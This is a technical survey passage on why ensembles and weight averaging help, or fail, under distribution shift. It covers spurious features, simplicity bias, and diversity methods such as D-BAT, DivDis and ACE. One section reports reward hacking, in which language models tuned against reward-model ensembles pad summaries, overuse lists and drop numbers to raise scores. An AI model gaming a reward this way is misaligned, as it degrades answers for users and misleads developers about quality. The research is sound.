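Lin and colleagues built a dataset to match their model, MultiColorMNIST, made up of handwritten digit images with 32 coloured patches each. In training, the digit determines the colour of each patch. For a 5, for example, one patch is always white and another is always yellow. Every patch therefore predicts the label perfectly, as does the shape of the digit. In the test images, each patch takes a random colour with probability p.

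They trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 64 units, varying only the random initialisation, and repeated the experiment with 20 seeds. The mean accuracies were:

| p | First member | Second member | Ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95.8% | 96.1% | 98.1% |
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

To check that the networks relied on different patches, the researchers blacked out one patch at a time and recorded how much the predictions changed. Each network relied on a different subset of the patches, and the ensemble relied on more patches than either network alone. Averaging did not help on a version of the dataset with only one spurious feature.

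Larger ensembles did better still, but with diminishing returns. In a separate set of runs at p = 0.70, accuracy rose from 71.7% with one network to 78.9% with two, 84.4% with four, 85.6% with eight and 86.8% with sixteen. The variance formula predicts this levelling-off when members share some of their spurious features, though the researchers did not estimate the overlap.

The experiment confirms that networks trained with different seeds can rely on different cues, and that averaging then helps. It is less clear that the networks recognised the digits at all, because the patches remain informative after the shift. At p = 0.90, a patch still has its training colour in about 19% of the images and each of the other nine colours in about 9%, so an ensemble can improve just by combining more of these weak clues. By a rough calculation, a rule that ignored the digit and counted which label the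 32 colours favoured would be right more than half the time, well above the ensemble's 29.3%. The test's design also favours ensembles, because it has many equally useful spurious features that fail independently.

### Averaging parameters instead of outputs

A weight-averaged network takes no more compute to run than one member, but the method works only if the members' parameters are compatible. Lin and colleagues note that averaging two networks trained from different random initialisations often gives accuracy close to random guessing. This rules out weight averaging for a standard deep ensemble, but the method usually works when the members are fine-tuned from one pretrained network.

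Ramé and colleagues show why averaging the members' parameters often gives similar results to averaging their outputs. When the members' parameters are close together, the difference between the two results shrinks with the square of the distance between those parameters. But members that are close together also tend to make similar predictions, which limits the gain from averaging.

Their method, Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA), tries to balance the two. It fine-tunes one pretrained network many times, each time changing the order of the data, the random alterations to the training images, and settings such as the learning rate. It then averages the weights of the resulting networks, or adds the networks to the average one by one and keeps only those that improve accuracy on validation data. The settings have to stay within moderate ranges, because networks trained with extreme settings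 may perform badly when averaged. In an experiment with OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, the researchers trained on clip art, product pictures and photographs and tested on art. Averaging the networks' weights was slightly but consistently better than averaging their outputs.

Lin and colleagues offer an explanation for this advantage. In their model, a network has one layer that selects features and another that weights them. If only one of two members uses a feature, averaging their weights halves its strength in both layers and leaves a quarter of its effect, while a feature that both use keeps its full effect. Shared features therefore count four times as much as unshared ones under weight averaging, but only twice as much under output averaging. The greater emphasis on shared features helps if they are mostly invariant and hurts if they are mostly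 spurious. If the members share no features, the two methods make the same predictions.

For two members with equal numbers of features, let rᵥ be the fraction of invariant features they share and rₛ the fraction of spurious ones. The formulas for t become:

- Output averaging: t = √2 (nᵥ + (1 − p)nₛ) / √(nₛ(1 + rₛ))
- Weight averaging: t = √2 (nᵥ(1 + rᵥ) + (1 − p)nₛ(1 + rₛ)) / √(nₛ(1 + 7rₛ))

In one simulation at p = 0.9, the members had five invariant and 20 spurious features each and shared four of the invariant ones but only one of the spurious ones. Weight averaging reached an accuracy of 99.9% and output averaging 98.9%. In the small example where the members share one feature of each kind, the advantage was tiny, with errors of 5.2% and 5.4%. (The proposition as printed swaps these two results, but the proof and the simulation agree on which is which.)

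The paper also says that weight averaging wins when rᵥ/rₛ exceeds 3(1 − p)nₛ/nᵥ, but this condition doesn't follow from the formulas. At p = 1 the threshold is zero, so weight averaging should win whenever the members share any invariant features. But if each member has ten invariant and 20 spurious features, and the members share half of each kind, output averaging wins, with a t of 2.58 against 2.24 for weight averaging. For small overlaps, the formulas imply a threshold of 3 + 2(1 − p)nₛ/nᵥ, so the fraction of invariant features that the members share must be more than three times the fraction of spurious features they share.

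Whether real networks meet this condition is unknown. Lin and colleagues present their account as the first explanation of why weight averaging beats output averaging out-of-distribution, but they acknowledge that the greater overlap in invariant features is a conjecture. Their evidence for it is indirect. When they combined a pretrained network with a version fine-tuned on ImageNet, weight averaging beat output averaging on variants of ImageNet but not on pictures of scenes, cars, textures and food. They reason that fine-tuning on ImageNet teaches few invariant features for those other tasks, so the two networks have few to share. Other differences between the datasets could also explain the result.

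### WiSE-FT and balanced confidence

The pretrained network in that comparison was CLIP, which can classify ImageNet pictures without any training on ImageNet. Fine-tuning it makes it more accurate on ImageNet but less accurate on average on five shifted test sets: newly collected photographs, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in unusual poses, and natural images that an earlier network got wrong. WiSE-FT, a method that Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, averages the parameters of the networks before and after fine-tuning:

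| Model | ImageNet | Mean of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP before fine-tuning | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| CLIP after fine-tuning | 81.3% | 53.8% |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| BANG | 81.6% | 64.9% |

Lin and colleagues found that a substantial part of WiSE-FT's gain came from images that both networks misclassified and the averaged network got right, although one would expect the gain to come from images that only one network misclassified. Some of these corrections could be chance effects of mixing parameters, so they subtracted the number of images that both networks got right and the averaged network got wrong, about 0.5% of each test set. Many corrections remained, especially on the shifted sets.

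The brown dog example predicts these corrections, but they can also occur without spurious features. Two networks may both rank the right class second for other reasons, and with many classes their first choices will often differ. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced each network give more direct evidence. The two networks drew on different regions, and the averaged network drew on a wider range. But the two networks had very different training data, so WiSE-FT doesn't show that a change of seed would be enough.

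On some of the shifted sets, including the artistic renditions, the averaged network did worse than the better of the two networks on images that only one of them got right. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned network's overconfidence. On the set of natural images that an earlier network got wrong, the fine-tuned network was right 37% of the time but gave its chosen class an average probability of over 0.7.

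Their counting model shows how this can make the average less accurate. In the example with two invariant and three spurious features per member, suppose one member's scores are more than five times as large as the other's. The average then picks whichever class that member scores highest, and the other member's scores matter only when there is a tie. At p = 0.9, the error rises from 2.7% to 6.5%, still below the 13.5% of either member alone.

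The proposed remedy, Balanced Averaging (BANG), makes the fine-tuned network less confident before averaging. One way is label smoothing, which lowers the target probability of the true class from 1 to a value such as 0.9 and spreads the remainder over the other classes. Another is Mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images and their labels. Average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 63.0% with WiSE-FT to 63.9% with label smoothing, 64.7% with Mixup and 64.9% with both.

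Better balance may not account for all of this gain, because the two techniques also improve the fine-tuned network itself, from 53.8% to 56.6% on the shifted sets. To separate the effects, the researchers reduced the ordinary fine-tuned network's weight in the average. This raised accuracy to 64.1%, a gain a little over half the size of BANG's. But they chose the best weight separately for each shifted set, which a developer couldn't do without labelled deployment data. Rescaling only the last layer had no effect. More ordinary changes to the training images, such as flips and rotations, brought the average's accuracy to between 63.1% and 63.4%.

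BANG's averaged network also corrected more of the fine-tuned network's errors on images that the pretrained network got right. These corrections made up 13.4% of all cases, up from 10.6% with WiSE-FT. So better-balanced confidence probably explains part of the improvement, although the experiment cannot show exactly how much.

### When the spurious features fail together

Much of the theory of out-of-distribution generalisation concerns how a model performs under the worst possible shift. By that standard an ensemble is no safer than its members, because it still uses spurious features. In the example with two members, an adversary can make all six spurious features point to "cow" in pictures of dogs. The ensemble then misclassifies almost every dog, because six features point to "cow" and only four to "dog". Adding members doesn't help, since with M such members the count is 3M to 2M. A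 model that used only the invariant features would be right every time.

Lin and colleagues accept this but consider the standard too pessimistic. Methods that try to learn only invariant features, such as invariant risk minimisation, have strong guarantees for simple linear models. On real datasets, however, they have repeatedly failed to outperform ordinary training, while averaging has often done well. Analysing how likely a model is to fail can explain that success where a worst-case analysis can't, because many spurious features are unlikely to all point to the same wrong class.

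That improbability depends on spurious features failing independently. In Beery and colleagues' camera traps, a new location can change the background, lighting and camera at once. If these changes push predictions towards the same wrong class, the features behave more like one spurious feature than several, even without an adversary.

Another assumption of the model is that a spurious feature becomes at worst uninformative. Even at p = 1 it points to the true class as often as to any other, so the average margin never falls below nᵥ. Ramé and colleagues found that weight averaging fails in a harder case, ColoredMNIST, where the relation between colour and label reverses at test time. In their terms, the reversal increases the bias, which averaging leaves unchanged. Averaging helps when the inputs look unfamiliar but the relation between features and labels still holds, because variance then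 dominates.

The two accounts are compatible. As an ensemble grows, its prediction approaches the average over all the networks the training procedure could produce, and the bias is the error of that average. If the networks rely on many spurious features that favour different answers after the shift, the average can be right even though most of the networks are wrong. But if they all rely on colour and the colours have reversed, the average is as wrong as the individual predictions.

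## What happens when the members share a shortcut

Averaging cancels spurious features only if the members rely on different ones. Using different seeds doesn't guarantee this, because all members are trained the same way and some cues are much easier to learn than others. If grass is far easier to detect than the shape of a cow, every member may learn to rely on grass, and the averaged prediction will rely on it too.

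### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. Researchers had often used it to explain why neural networks do well on new data. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied its drawbacks in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using artificial data in which they could state exactly how simple each feature was. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to get the best accuracy the feature allows. With a linear feature, one class has low values and the other high values, so a single threshold separates them. With a "5-slab" feature, the two classes alternate in five bands of values, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

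One of their datasets has 50 features that each predict the label perfectly. One feature is linear and the other 49 are 5-slab features, which are more complex. To see which features a trained network used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' performance to chance, while shuffling all 49 others at once had practically no effect on their outputs. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way, and one network still used only the linear feature when there were 249 complex ones. When the researchers removed the linear feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex features.

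Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. The data have one linear feature, one 3-slab feature and many inputs of pure noise. After training, the weights on the linear feature are larger than those on the slab feature by a factor of roughly √d, where d is the number of inputs. A rough explanation is that the linear feature rises with the label, so the network can lower its loss immediately by making its output rise with that feature. The slab feature has one class in the middle and the other on both sides, so making the output rise or fall with it doesn't lower the loss at first. By the time the network could use the slab feature, the linear feature has already removed most of the loss.

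The effect also appeared in images. The researchers joined handwritten digits to photographs, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks, including a ResNet-50, relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy given only the photographs. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that such demonstrations use semi-synthetic data because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition. They propose a rigorous definition of simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

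### Ensembles of networks with the same bias

Shah and colleagues tested ensembles on two datasets. In the first, all the features were 5-slab features, so none was easier than the rest. Networks with different random initialisations relied on different features. Each network scored about 75% on test data because the training set was small. Averaging five networks improved accuracy by about 15%, and averaging ten improved it by about 20%.

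The second dataset had one noisy linear feature and many perfectly predictive 7-slab features. The linear feature carried no information for half of the examples, so a classifier that used only this feature could score at most 75% (by getting all of the informative half right and half of the rest). Every network relied on it and scored 75%. Ensembles of three, five and ten members also scored 75%, because the members misclassified the same examples.

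These tests used in-distribution data, so they show that an ensemble can miss better features even before any shift. If the linear feature then stopped predicting the label, all the members would fail together. Making the random initial parameters ten times larger or smaller did not change the bias. Starting from a network that had already learned the complex features reduced the bias, but the network still picked up the linear feature during further training.

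Shah and colleagues suggest that ensembles in practice gain by combining several simple but noisy features, such as colour and texture, rather than by learning complex ones such as shape. This is compatible with the cancellation that Lin and colleagues describe, which requires several spurious features of similar strength. Shah and colleagues also hypothesize that real shortcuts are usually the simplest features available, but this is less certain. If a spurious feature is harder to learn than the invariant one, the bias toward simple features would protect the network.

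Lin and colleagues created SingleColorMNIST, the least favourable case for an ensemble. It is like their dataset with 32 coloured patches, except that all the patches in an image have the same colour, so there is only one spurious feature. As before, the colour always identifies the digit in training and is random with probability p in testing. Since a random colour is the right one a tenth of the time, a rule based only on colour would have an accuracy of 1 − 0.9p.

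| p | Colour-only rule | One network | Ensemble of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| 0.3 | 73% | 72.9% | 72.9% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| 0.7 | 37% | 37.4% | 37.4% |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

The networks scored almost exactly what they would have scored by ignoring the digit. Adding members had helped with 32 independent patches, but it didn't help here. At p = 0.7, sixteen networks together were 37.4% accurate.

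### Making the shortcut harder to learn

Between these extremes there should be shortcuts that some members learn and others don't. Hidayat looked for them by varying how hard the shortcut was to memorise. The study is a bachelor's thesis from January 2026, not a peer-reviewed paper, and its networks are tiny, but it gives unusually direct evidence on when a deep ensemble helps. It repeats each main experiment on five versions of the dataset, with four training runs on each, and the code is public.

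The images are handwritten digits from MNIST, shown as black silhouettes on photographs from CIFAR-10. Each digit appears on N photographs that no other digit uses, so the background always identifies the digit during training. To classify every training image by the background alone, a network has to recognise only ten photographs when N = 1 but 640 when N = 64, at which point reading the digit is easier.

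The main test keeps the same photographs but shuffles which digits they appear with. Besides accuracy, Hidayat recorded how often the prediction was the digit that the background had gone with in training. The network was a LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, and the loss was mean squared error. The results for one network and for an ensemble of eight were:

| Photographs per digit | One network | Ensemble of eight | Gain |
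|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 37.5% | 42.1% | 4.6 points |
| 8 | 71.3% | 88.4% | 17.1 points |
| 32 or more | Over 91% | Slightly higher | Small |

When N was very small, predictions followed the background almost 100% of the time, and averaging did not prevent this. The digits were recognizable, since a LeNet trained on digits without backgrounds reached about 94% accuracy even at N = 1. The gain from averaging was largest at N = 8 (95% confidence interval 8.4 to 26.8 points), and most of it came from the second member. The choice of networks also affected accuracy most at intermediate N, which suggests that some training runs produced networks that relied on the background much more than others.

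The share of predictions that followed the background fell from 26.9% with one network to 16.3% with eight. The proportional reduction is probably larger than these figures suggest. The ensemble's accuracy and its background-following rate add up to 104.7%, which is possible only if some of the shuffled images kept a background that matched their digit. If the shuffling was random, about a tenth of the images would still match, and even a classifier that ignored backgrounds would have a rate of 10%. Averaging would then have removed more than half of the background-following above that level. Hidayat points out that the rate describes only the averaged prediction, so it can't show how much each member used the background.

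### Why the gain peaks in the middle

A simple voting calculation produces a similar pattern. Suppose five members classify an image by majority vote, and a shortcut is misleading on that image. Each member independently follows the shortcut with probability q and otherwise classifies the image correctly.

| Chance that one member follows the shortcut | Chance that a majority does | Effect of voting on accuracy |
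|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9% | +9.1 points |
| 30% | 16.3% | +13.7 points |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 83.7% | −13.7 points |
| 90% | 99.1% | −9.1 points |

Voting improves accuracy when most members avoid the shortcut and reduces it when most follow it. It changes nothing when all or none of them follow it. Consistent with this, Hidayat found that ensembles could be less accurate than single networks at very small N, but the match is only rough. At N = 4 a single network was wrong more often than right, so voting should have lowered accuracy, yet the ensemble gained 4.6 points. A real ensemble averages probabilities, so the members' confidence matters as well as their votes, and some backgrounds are presumably easier to memorise than others.

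The second test in the thesis suggests that it also matters whether members make the same mistakes. It places the digits on photographs that never appeared in training. The largest gain came at N = 4, where accuracy rose from 45.7% with one network to 67.6% with eight, compared with a rise from 37.5% to 42.1% on the shuffled backgrounds. A shuffled photograph points every member that memorised it to the same wrong digit. Different members may match an unfamiliar photograph to different training photographs, so their mistakes can cancel. Hidayat warns that the two tests are not directly comparable, because new photographs also change what the images look like.

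### The choice of loss and network

The 17-point gain at N = 8 was measured with squared error and depends heavily on the loss function. With cross-entropy at N = 8, one network scored about 38% and an ensemble of eight about 37%, which are 33.1 and 51.1 points lower than with squared error. Averaging therefore did not help at the N where it had seemed most useful. The largest gain with cross-entropy at any N was 5.3 points, at N = 16, with a confidence interval of 0.3 to 9.9. All the runs used one training recipe with a high, constant learning rate, and a recipe tuned for cross-entropy might do better. But most deep ensembles use cross-entropy, so the 17-point gain is a poor guide to how much they will gain from averaging.

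Other architectures kept relying on the background at larger values of N. At N = 8, a single LeNet reached 71.3%, while a Wide ResNet with about 175,000 parameters reached 13.0% and one with about 369,000 reached 26.6%. Hidayat suggests that networks with more capacity can memorise more backgrounds, but capacity can't be the whole explanation, since the larger Wide ResNet did better than the smaller one.

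Two of the smaller Wide ResNets have roughly as many parameters as one of the larger. At N = 16, the single larger network beat this two-member ensemble by 25.4 points, with a confidence interval of 7.4 to 42.5. Hidayat left out results from networks that hadn't learned the training task properly, which removed 6 of 20 results for the smaller architecture at N = 16 and 1 of 10 for the larger. The comparison covers only two-member ensembles, so it doesn't show how larger ones would perform.

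The shortcut in this dataset also predicts the label perfectly during training, whereas real spurious correlations are often partial. The thesis includes no dataset with a partial correlation, such as Waterbirds. Exceptions in the training data could change how many members learn the shortcut and how strongly they rely on it.

### Reward models with the same blind spots

Language models offer a harder test, because developers often train one model to get high scores from another. A reward model learns from examples of human preferences to score a response by how likely people are to prefer it. Developers use these scores to choose among several responses from a language model, or to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when the language model gets high scores by exploiting the reward model's errors. For instance, if raters tended to prefer longer answers,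 the reward model may give padding a high score.

An ensemble of reward models should help if its members overrate different responses. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with T5 language models of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They pretrained five models of each size from scratch, with different seeds, and fine-tuned each one five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with their source. This gave them 25 reward models per size for each task.

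The 25 models were almost equally accurate in-distribution. For the 3-billion-parameter models on Reddit summaries, mean accuracy was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time on the Reddit and assistant tasks. Models that shared a pretraining seed agreed more and tended to make the same errors, such as overrating the same response.

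The researchers then built ensembles of five. Preference data determine only the difference between two responses' scores, so two reward models can agree on every comparison and still give scores on different levels. To make medians and minimums of the scores meaningful, the researchers trained each model to keep its scores near zero. They then compared the responses that each kind of reward model selected with those of the original language model. On Reddit summaries, a larger reward model judged the selected response better in the following shares of cases:

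| Reward model used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five members with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five members with separate pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it could have shared some of their errors. As a check, Eisenstein and colleagues also used PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare responses. Its comparisons confirmed that ensembles did better than single reward models. They also revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning than the larger reward model had, evidently because an evaluator trained on the same data can miss some of the same faults.

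Even pretraining the members separately did not remove the biases they all learned from the preference data. About 8% of the assistant responses in those data were lists, among preferred and rejected responses alike. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50% of the model's responses were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, and the passages they copied from the original post were also about twice as long. When the reward was for factual accuracy, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary that states less can contain fewer errors. Ensembles helped little on that task, and separate pretraining made hardly any difference. Eisenstein and colleagues think all the members had learned to give short summaries high scores.

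Reinforcement learning also makes shared errors more harmful than an ordinary distribution shift does, because training changes the language model in whatever direction raises its score. The model therefore tends to move towards responses that every member overrates, whereas a photograph of a cow in a new place isn't chosen to fool the classifier. This is closer to the adversary who makes all the spurious features point to one class than to the random shifts in Lin and colleagues' calculations. Eisenstein and colleagues add that the responses drift far from the preference data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

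In the same year, Coste and colleagues got more encouraging results and argued that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking, but they used synthetic preference labels instead of human ones. Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different reward-model design, describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their final layer, and others that use LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added parameters. In a comparison it cites, the LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking. Another approach averages the parameters of reward models trained under different conditions.

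If the members share a pretrained network, these savings come with worse performance. Eisenstein and colleagues got their best results with separate pretraining, and the difference persisted up to 3 billion parameters. But today's largest models are far bigger, and training several from scratch would be very expensive.

### Language models from different developers

One might hope to avoid shared errors by combining language models from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested how independent such models are with multiple-choice questions. Its main measure is how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong:

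agreement when both err = P(f(x) = g(x) | f(x) ≠ y and g(x) ≠ y)

Here f(x) and g(x) are the two models' answers and y is the correct one. With four options, two models that chose at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Like κ, the measure accounts for the models' accuracy, in this case by leaving out questions that either model answered correctly.

The study found that language models' errors are correlated. The correlation was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, so mixing developers and architectures does help. But it was also substantially higher for more accurate models. The members of an ensemble built from the strongest available models may therefore fail together more often than weaker ones would. Two other measures, overall agreement and agreement when at least one model is wrong, gave similar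 results.

Correlated errors can have causes other than a shared shortcut. The study notes that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and that accurate models may choose the closer ones more often. Some questions are also harder for every model. To show that a particular spurious feature is responsible, researchers would have to change only that feature, as Hidayat did with the backgrounds.

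Shared errors cause trouble even when nobody averages the models' answers. Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another, and a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark the mistake as correct. In their study of model similarity and this use of models as judges, Goel and colleagues had Google's Gemma 2 27B judge 38 models with between 135 million and 72 billion parameters, on about 8,700 answers each. Several of those models were other versions of Gemma 2. If common origins have the effect that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports, these versions are the most likely to share the judge's errors.

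## Training the members to disagree

Ordinary training does not reward an ensemble member for finding a rule that the other members lack. A developer can change this by adding a loss term that penalises agreement. All the members should give the right answer on the labelled training data, so useful disagreement has to occur on other inputs. Three of the methods below (D-BAT, DivDis and ACE) therefore compare the members' predictions on a second, unlabelled set of inputs.

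### An example with two features

Suppose each input has a colour and a shape, each either 0 or 1, and in training both always equal the label. The training data then contain only (0, 0), labelled 0, and (1, 1), labelled 1. Four rules fit them perfectly, and they differ only on the two combinations that never occur in training:

| Rule | Colour 1, shape 0 | Colour 0, shape 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the colour | 1 | 0 |
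| Follow the shape | 0 | 1 |
| Answer 1 only if both are 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 1 if either is 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose colour is easier to learn, so the first member follows it. D-BAT (Diversity-By-disAgreement Training), which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced, trains a second member with a penalty on each unlabelled input:

A = −log( p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0) )

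Here p₁(0) is the probability the first member assigns to class 0, and so on. If each member drew a label at random from its own probabilities, the expression in brackets would be the chance that the two labels differ.

Suppose the first member gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 on an input with colour 1 and shape 0. If the second member also follows the colour and gives 0.9, the expression in brackets is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If it follows the shape and gives class 1 only 0.1, the expression is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. The last two rules in the table agree with the colour rule on one mismatched input and disagree on the other, so their average penalty is 0.96. The shape rule has the lowest penalty, although nobody has labelled a mismatched input.

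Pagliardini and colleagues prove a version of this result. The result requires the unlabelled data to contain mismatched inputs. On the matched inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), all four rules give the same answers, so the penalty can't favour any of them.

### D-BAT

The full method trains the members one after another:

1. Train the first member in the ordinary way.
2. Train the second member on the labelled data, adding α times the average penalty on the unlabelled data. The constant α sets how much disagreement counts.
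3. Train any further members in the same way, penalising agreement with the earlier ones.
4. Average the members, or use some labelled data from the new setting to choose one.

With more than two classes, the penalty treats one member's predicted class as class 1 and all other classes as class 0. Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training two members at once but found it unstable.

They justify the method with an upper bound. Let T be the set of functions that fit the training data as well as possible, and assume that at least one of them is also right on the shifted data. The first member's error there can then be no greater than its largest disagreement with any function in T:

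L(h₁, h_true) ≤ max over h₂ in T of L(h₁, h₂)

The right-hand side needs no labels from the shifted data. D-BAT's second member is an attempt to find the function that reaches this maximum.

The experiments used two members, and the reported accuracy is that of the member that did better on validation data. Two of the datasets have a complete correlation. One contains digits whose colour always identifies them, and the other contains the pairs of digits and vehicles from Shah and colleagues' work, where the vehicle is the intended feature. Camelyon17 contains tissue images for cancer detection, and its test images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data.

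| Dataset | Ordinary training | D-BAT with unlabelled test images | D-BAT with other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | See below |
| Digits and vehicles | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 88.7% | Not reported |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The last column shows how much the gain depends on how well the unlabelled images match the test images. For the digits and vehicles, most of the gain disappeared when the unlabelled images showed things such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. For Camelyon17, about two thirds of the gain remained when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital. In a five-digit version of the coloured digits, the unlabelled images showed the other five digits in random colours, and accuracy still rose from 27.1% to 90.1%. On Office-Home, the pictures of everyday objects, D-BAT made no clear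 difference to the better single member.

Averaging the two members gave 87.5% on Waterbirds and 91.9% on Camelyon17, less than the better member alone in both cases. This happens because D-BAT trains its members to disagree. If one member gives the right class a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, which indicates uncertainty without identifying the right class. D-BAT is therefore mainly a way to produce candidate models, unlike a deep ensemble, whose members make varied errors that cancel when averaged.

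### DivDis

Complete disagreement doesn't prove that two members use different features. A member that gives the opposite of another's answer on every unlabelled input disagrees with it completely while using the same feature. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis, the method their paper is named after, to avoid this. It trains one network with a shared body and several heads, which are small classifiers on top. The loss has three parts:

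Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

L is the ordinary loss of head i on labelled data. I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads across the unlabelled data, or how much we learn about one head's prediction from the other's. It is zero if the predictions are independent and high if they always match or are always opposite. (Uncertainty researchers also use "mutual information" for a different quantity, which measures disagreement on a single input.) R keeps the share of unlabelled images that each head assigns to each class close to an expected share, usually that of the training labels. Without R, a head could reach zero mutual information by giving every unlabelled image the same label.

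The developer then has to choose a head. DivDis ranks the unlabelled images by how much the heads' predictions differ, a person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that is most accurate on them. The default is 16 labels, though one was enough in a test with digits and vehicles. A person can also look at heat maps of the training images to see which head relies on the intended part of the image.

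For the main test, Lee and colleagues removed from Waterbirds the 240 training images that break the correlation. The unlabelled data were the original validation images, in which the backgrounds are balanced. Every method had two members or heads:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, then choosing a member with labels | 36.0% |
| Members trained to have orthogonal gradients | 33.4% |
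| DivDis | 82.4% |

The labels alone don't explain DivDis's advantage, since choosing between two members that both rely on the background gains almost nothing (second row). The third row is the DivDis paper's implementation of a method by Teney and colleagues that, like local independence, trains the members towards orthogonal gradients. DivDis with four labels also beat two methods trained on 128 labelled images from the target distribution.

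On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled target data. On ordinary Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 85.6% when the researchers tuned it with group labels and 81.0% when they tuned it on average accuracy. On the portraits, its worst-group accuracy was much lower, at 55.0% with either tuning method.

### How the unlabelled data change the outcome

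D-BAT and DivDis differ in how often they push two members to disagree. D-BAT's penalty is lowest when the members disagree on every unlabelled input. DivDis pushes them towards independent predictions, which differ on half the inputs if each member splits its predictions evenly between two classes. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the intended and spurious features indicate different classes. In the two-feature example, it is 1 if the features conflict on every unlabelled input and 0.5 if all four feature combinations are equally common.

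The table below compares possible second members at both mix rates when the first member follows the colour. The last row is a trick rule that follows the colour on labelled images and reverses it on unlabelled ones. A network could learn this rule if the two sets looked different, for example because they came from different cameras. Mutual information is in bits, and lower values are better in every column.

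| Second member | D-BAT penalty, mix rate 1 | D-BAT penalty, mix rate 0.5 | Mutual information, mix rate 1 | Mutual information, mix rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.71 | 1.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Shape | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 only if both are 1 | 0.96 | 1.34 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Reversed colour on unlabelled inputs | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

At a mix rate of 1, the shape rule and the trick rule tie for the best score under D-BAT's penalty. At 0.5, the trick rule scores much better than the shape rule. Under mutual information, the shape rule scores best at 0.5, but at 1 it scores no better than a copy of the first member, because colour and shape are then exact opposites.

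*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (Benoit, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) derives the same pattern for straight-line classifiers of points on a plane. D-BAT finds the true rule at a mix rate of 1, and a version of DivDis that trains its members in turn finds it at 0.5. On the digits and vehicles, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the mix rate moved away from each method's best value. Changing the weight of the disagreement term or the number of members didn't make up for the loss.

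To know the mix rate in advance, a developer needs labels or some knowledge of the spurious feature. Natural deployment data may also contain few conflicts. If one cow in twenty stands on sand, both methods train the members to disagree on far more examples than the two features do.

### ACE

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address this by asking for disagreement on only some of the unlabelled inputs. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and for two heads ACE then repeats these steps:

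1. For each unlabelled input, calculate the probability that the first head answers 0 and the second 1, which is p₁(0) p₂(1), and the probability of the reverse.
2. Select the inputs with the highest probability of each pattern. With 1,000 unlabelled images and a lower bound of 0.1, ACE selects 50 for each.
3. Train the heads on the selected inputs as if the two different answers were their correct labels, along with the ordinary loss on the labelled data.

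The other unlabelled inputs have no effect in that round. Small initial differences between the heads thus grow into confident disagreement on the inputs where they already differ most. The number of selected inputs starts at zero and increases during training. A variant for uneven data drops the requirement that both patterns be equally common.

If the correlation is complete and the lower bound is no higher than the true mix rate, two heads that follow the two real features achieve the lowest possible loss. Daniels and colleagues show that such heads minimise D-BAT's loss only at a mix rate of 1, and DivDis's loss only when the two features are independent in the unlabelled data.

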